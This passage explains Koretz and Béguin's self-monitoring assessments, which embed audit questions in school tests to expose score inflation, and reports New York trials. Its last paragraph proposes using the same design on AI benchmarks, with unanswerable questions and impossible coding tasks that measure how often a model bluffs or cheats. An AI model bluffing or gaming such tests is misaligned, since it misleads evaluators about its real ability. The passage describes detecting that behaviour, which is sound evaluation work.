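For school testing, Koretz and Béguin proposed another kind of rule change. Their self-monitoring assessments place audit questions inside the main test to reveal score inflation as it happens. Separate audit tests have weaknesses besides pupils' effort. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades and is not given every year.

Some audit questions cover parts of the curriculum that the ordinary questions leave out, and others cover familiar content in an unfamiliar style. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 for problems on Pythagoras's theorem, because the answers were generally whole numbers. A question whose answer is not a whole number would show which pupils had learned only the ratios.

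It is unclear when to add such questions. If the test includes them from its first year, researchers can measure their difficulty before coaching begins, but nobody yet knows which patterns teachers will exploit. Question writers who wait can target known tricks, but by then coaching may have made the ordinary questions look easier than they are, leaving no reliable baseline.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reported the first three trials, all with New York State's mathematics tests. The state was a good place to test whether audit questions could detect score inflation because its scores were already known to be inflated. In eighth grade, they had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP scores had in four, and officials had publicly called the results misleading.

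Pupils might do worse on audit questions simply because those questions are harder. To allow for this, Koretz and colleagues compared the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions across groups of pupils. They expected the largest gap among pupils who had fallen just short of the "proficient" mark the year before, since teachers had the most to gain from coaching them.

In fourth grade, the gap was significantly larger for these pupils in all seven samples that were reliable enough to analyse. Results in the higher grades were weaker. Most seventh-grade audit questions were barely harder than the ordinary ones, probably because they were too similar to the ordinary ones to catch coached pupils. Many versions of the test also had room for only a few audit questions, which made the results noisy.

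One audit may have failed because the state had begun to make its tests less predictable. In one grade, the ordinary questions may have changed so much that the audit questions no longer stood out. That would be a more encouraging explanation, because it would mean the main test had become harder to coach for.

Koretz and Béguin expected self-monitoring tests to detect narrow preparation and also reduce the incentive for it. The trials tested only detection, so they do not show whether teachers would teach more broadly if these tests became routine.

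A benchmark could use the same design to check a model's behaviour. Its organizer could mix unanswerable questions into a science test, or impossible tasks into a programming test, and publish, beside each model's main score, how often it bluffed or cheated. A benchmark has room for hundreds of such items, so noise would be less of a problem than it was in New York. Developers would eventually learn to recognize these items, but Koretz and Béguin suggest a partial remedy, which is to prepare several different sets of audit questions at the start and rotate them from year to year.
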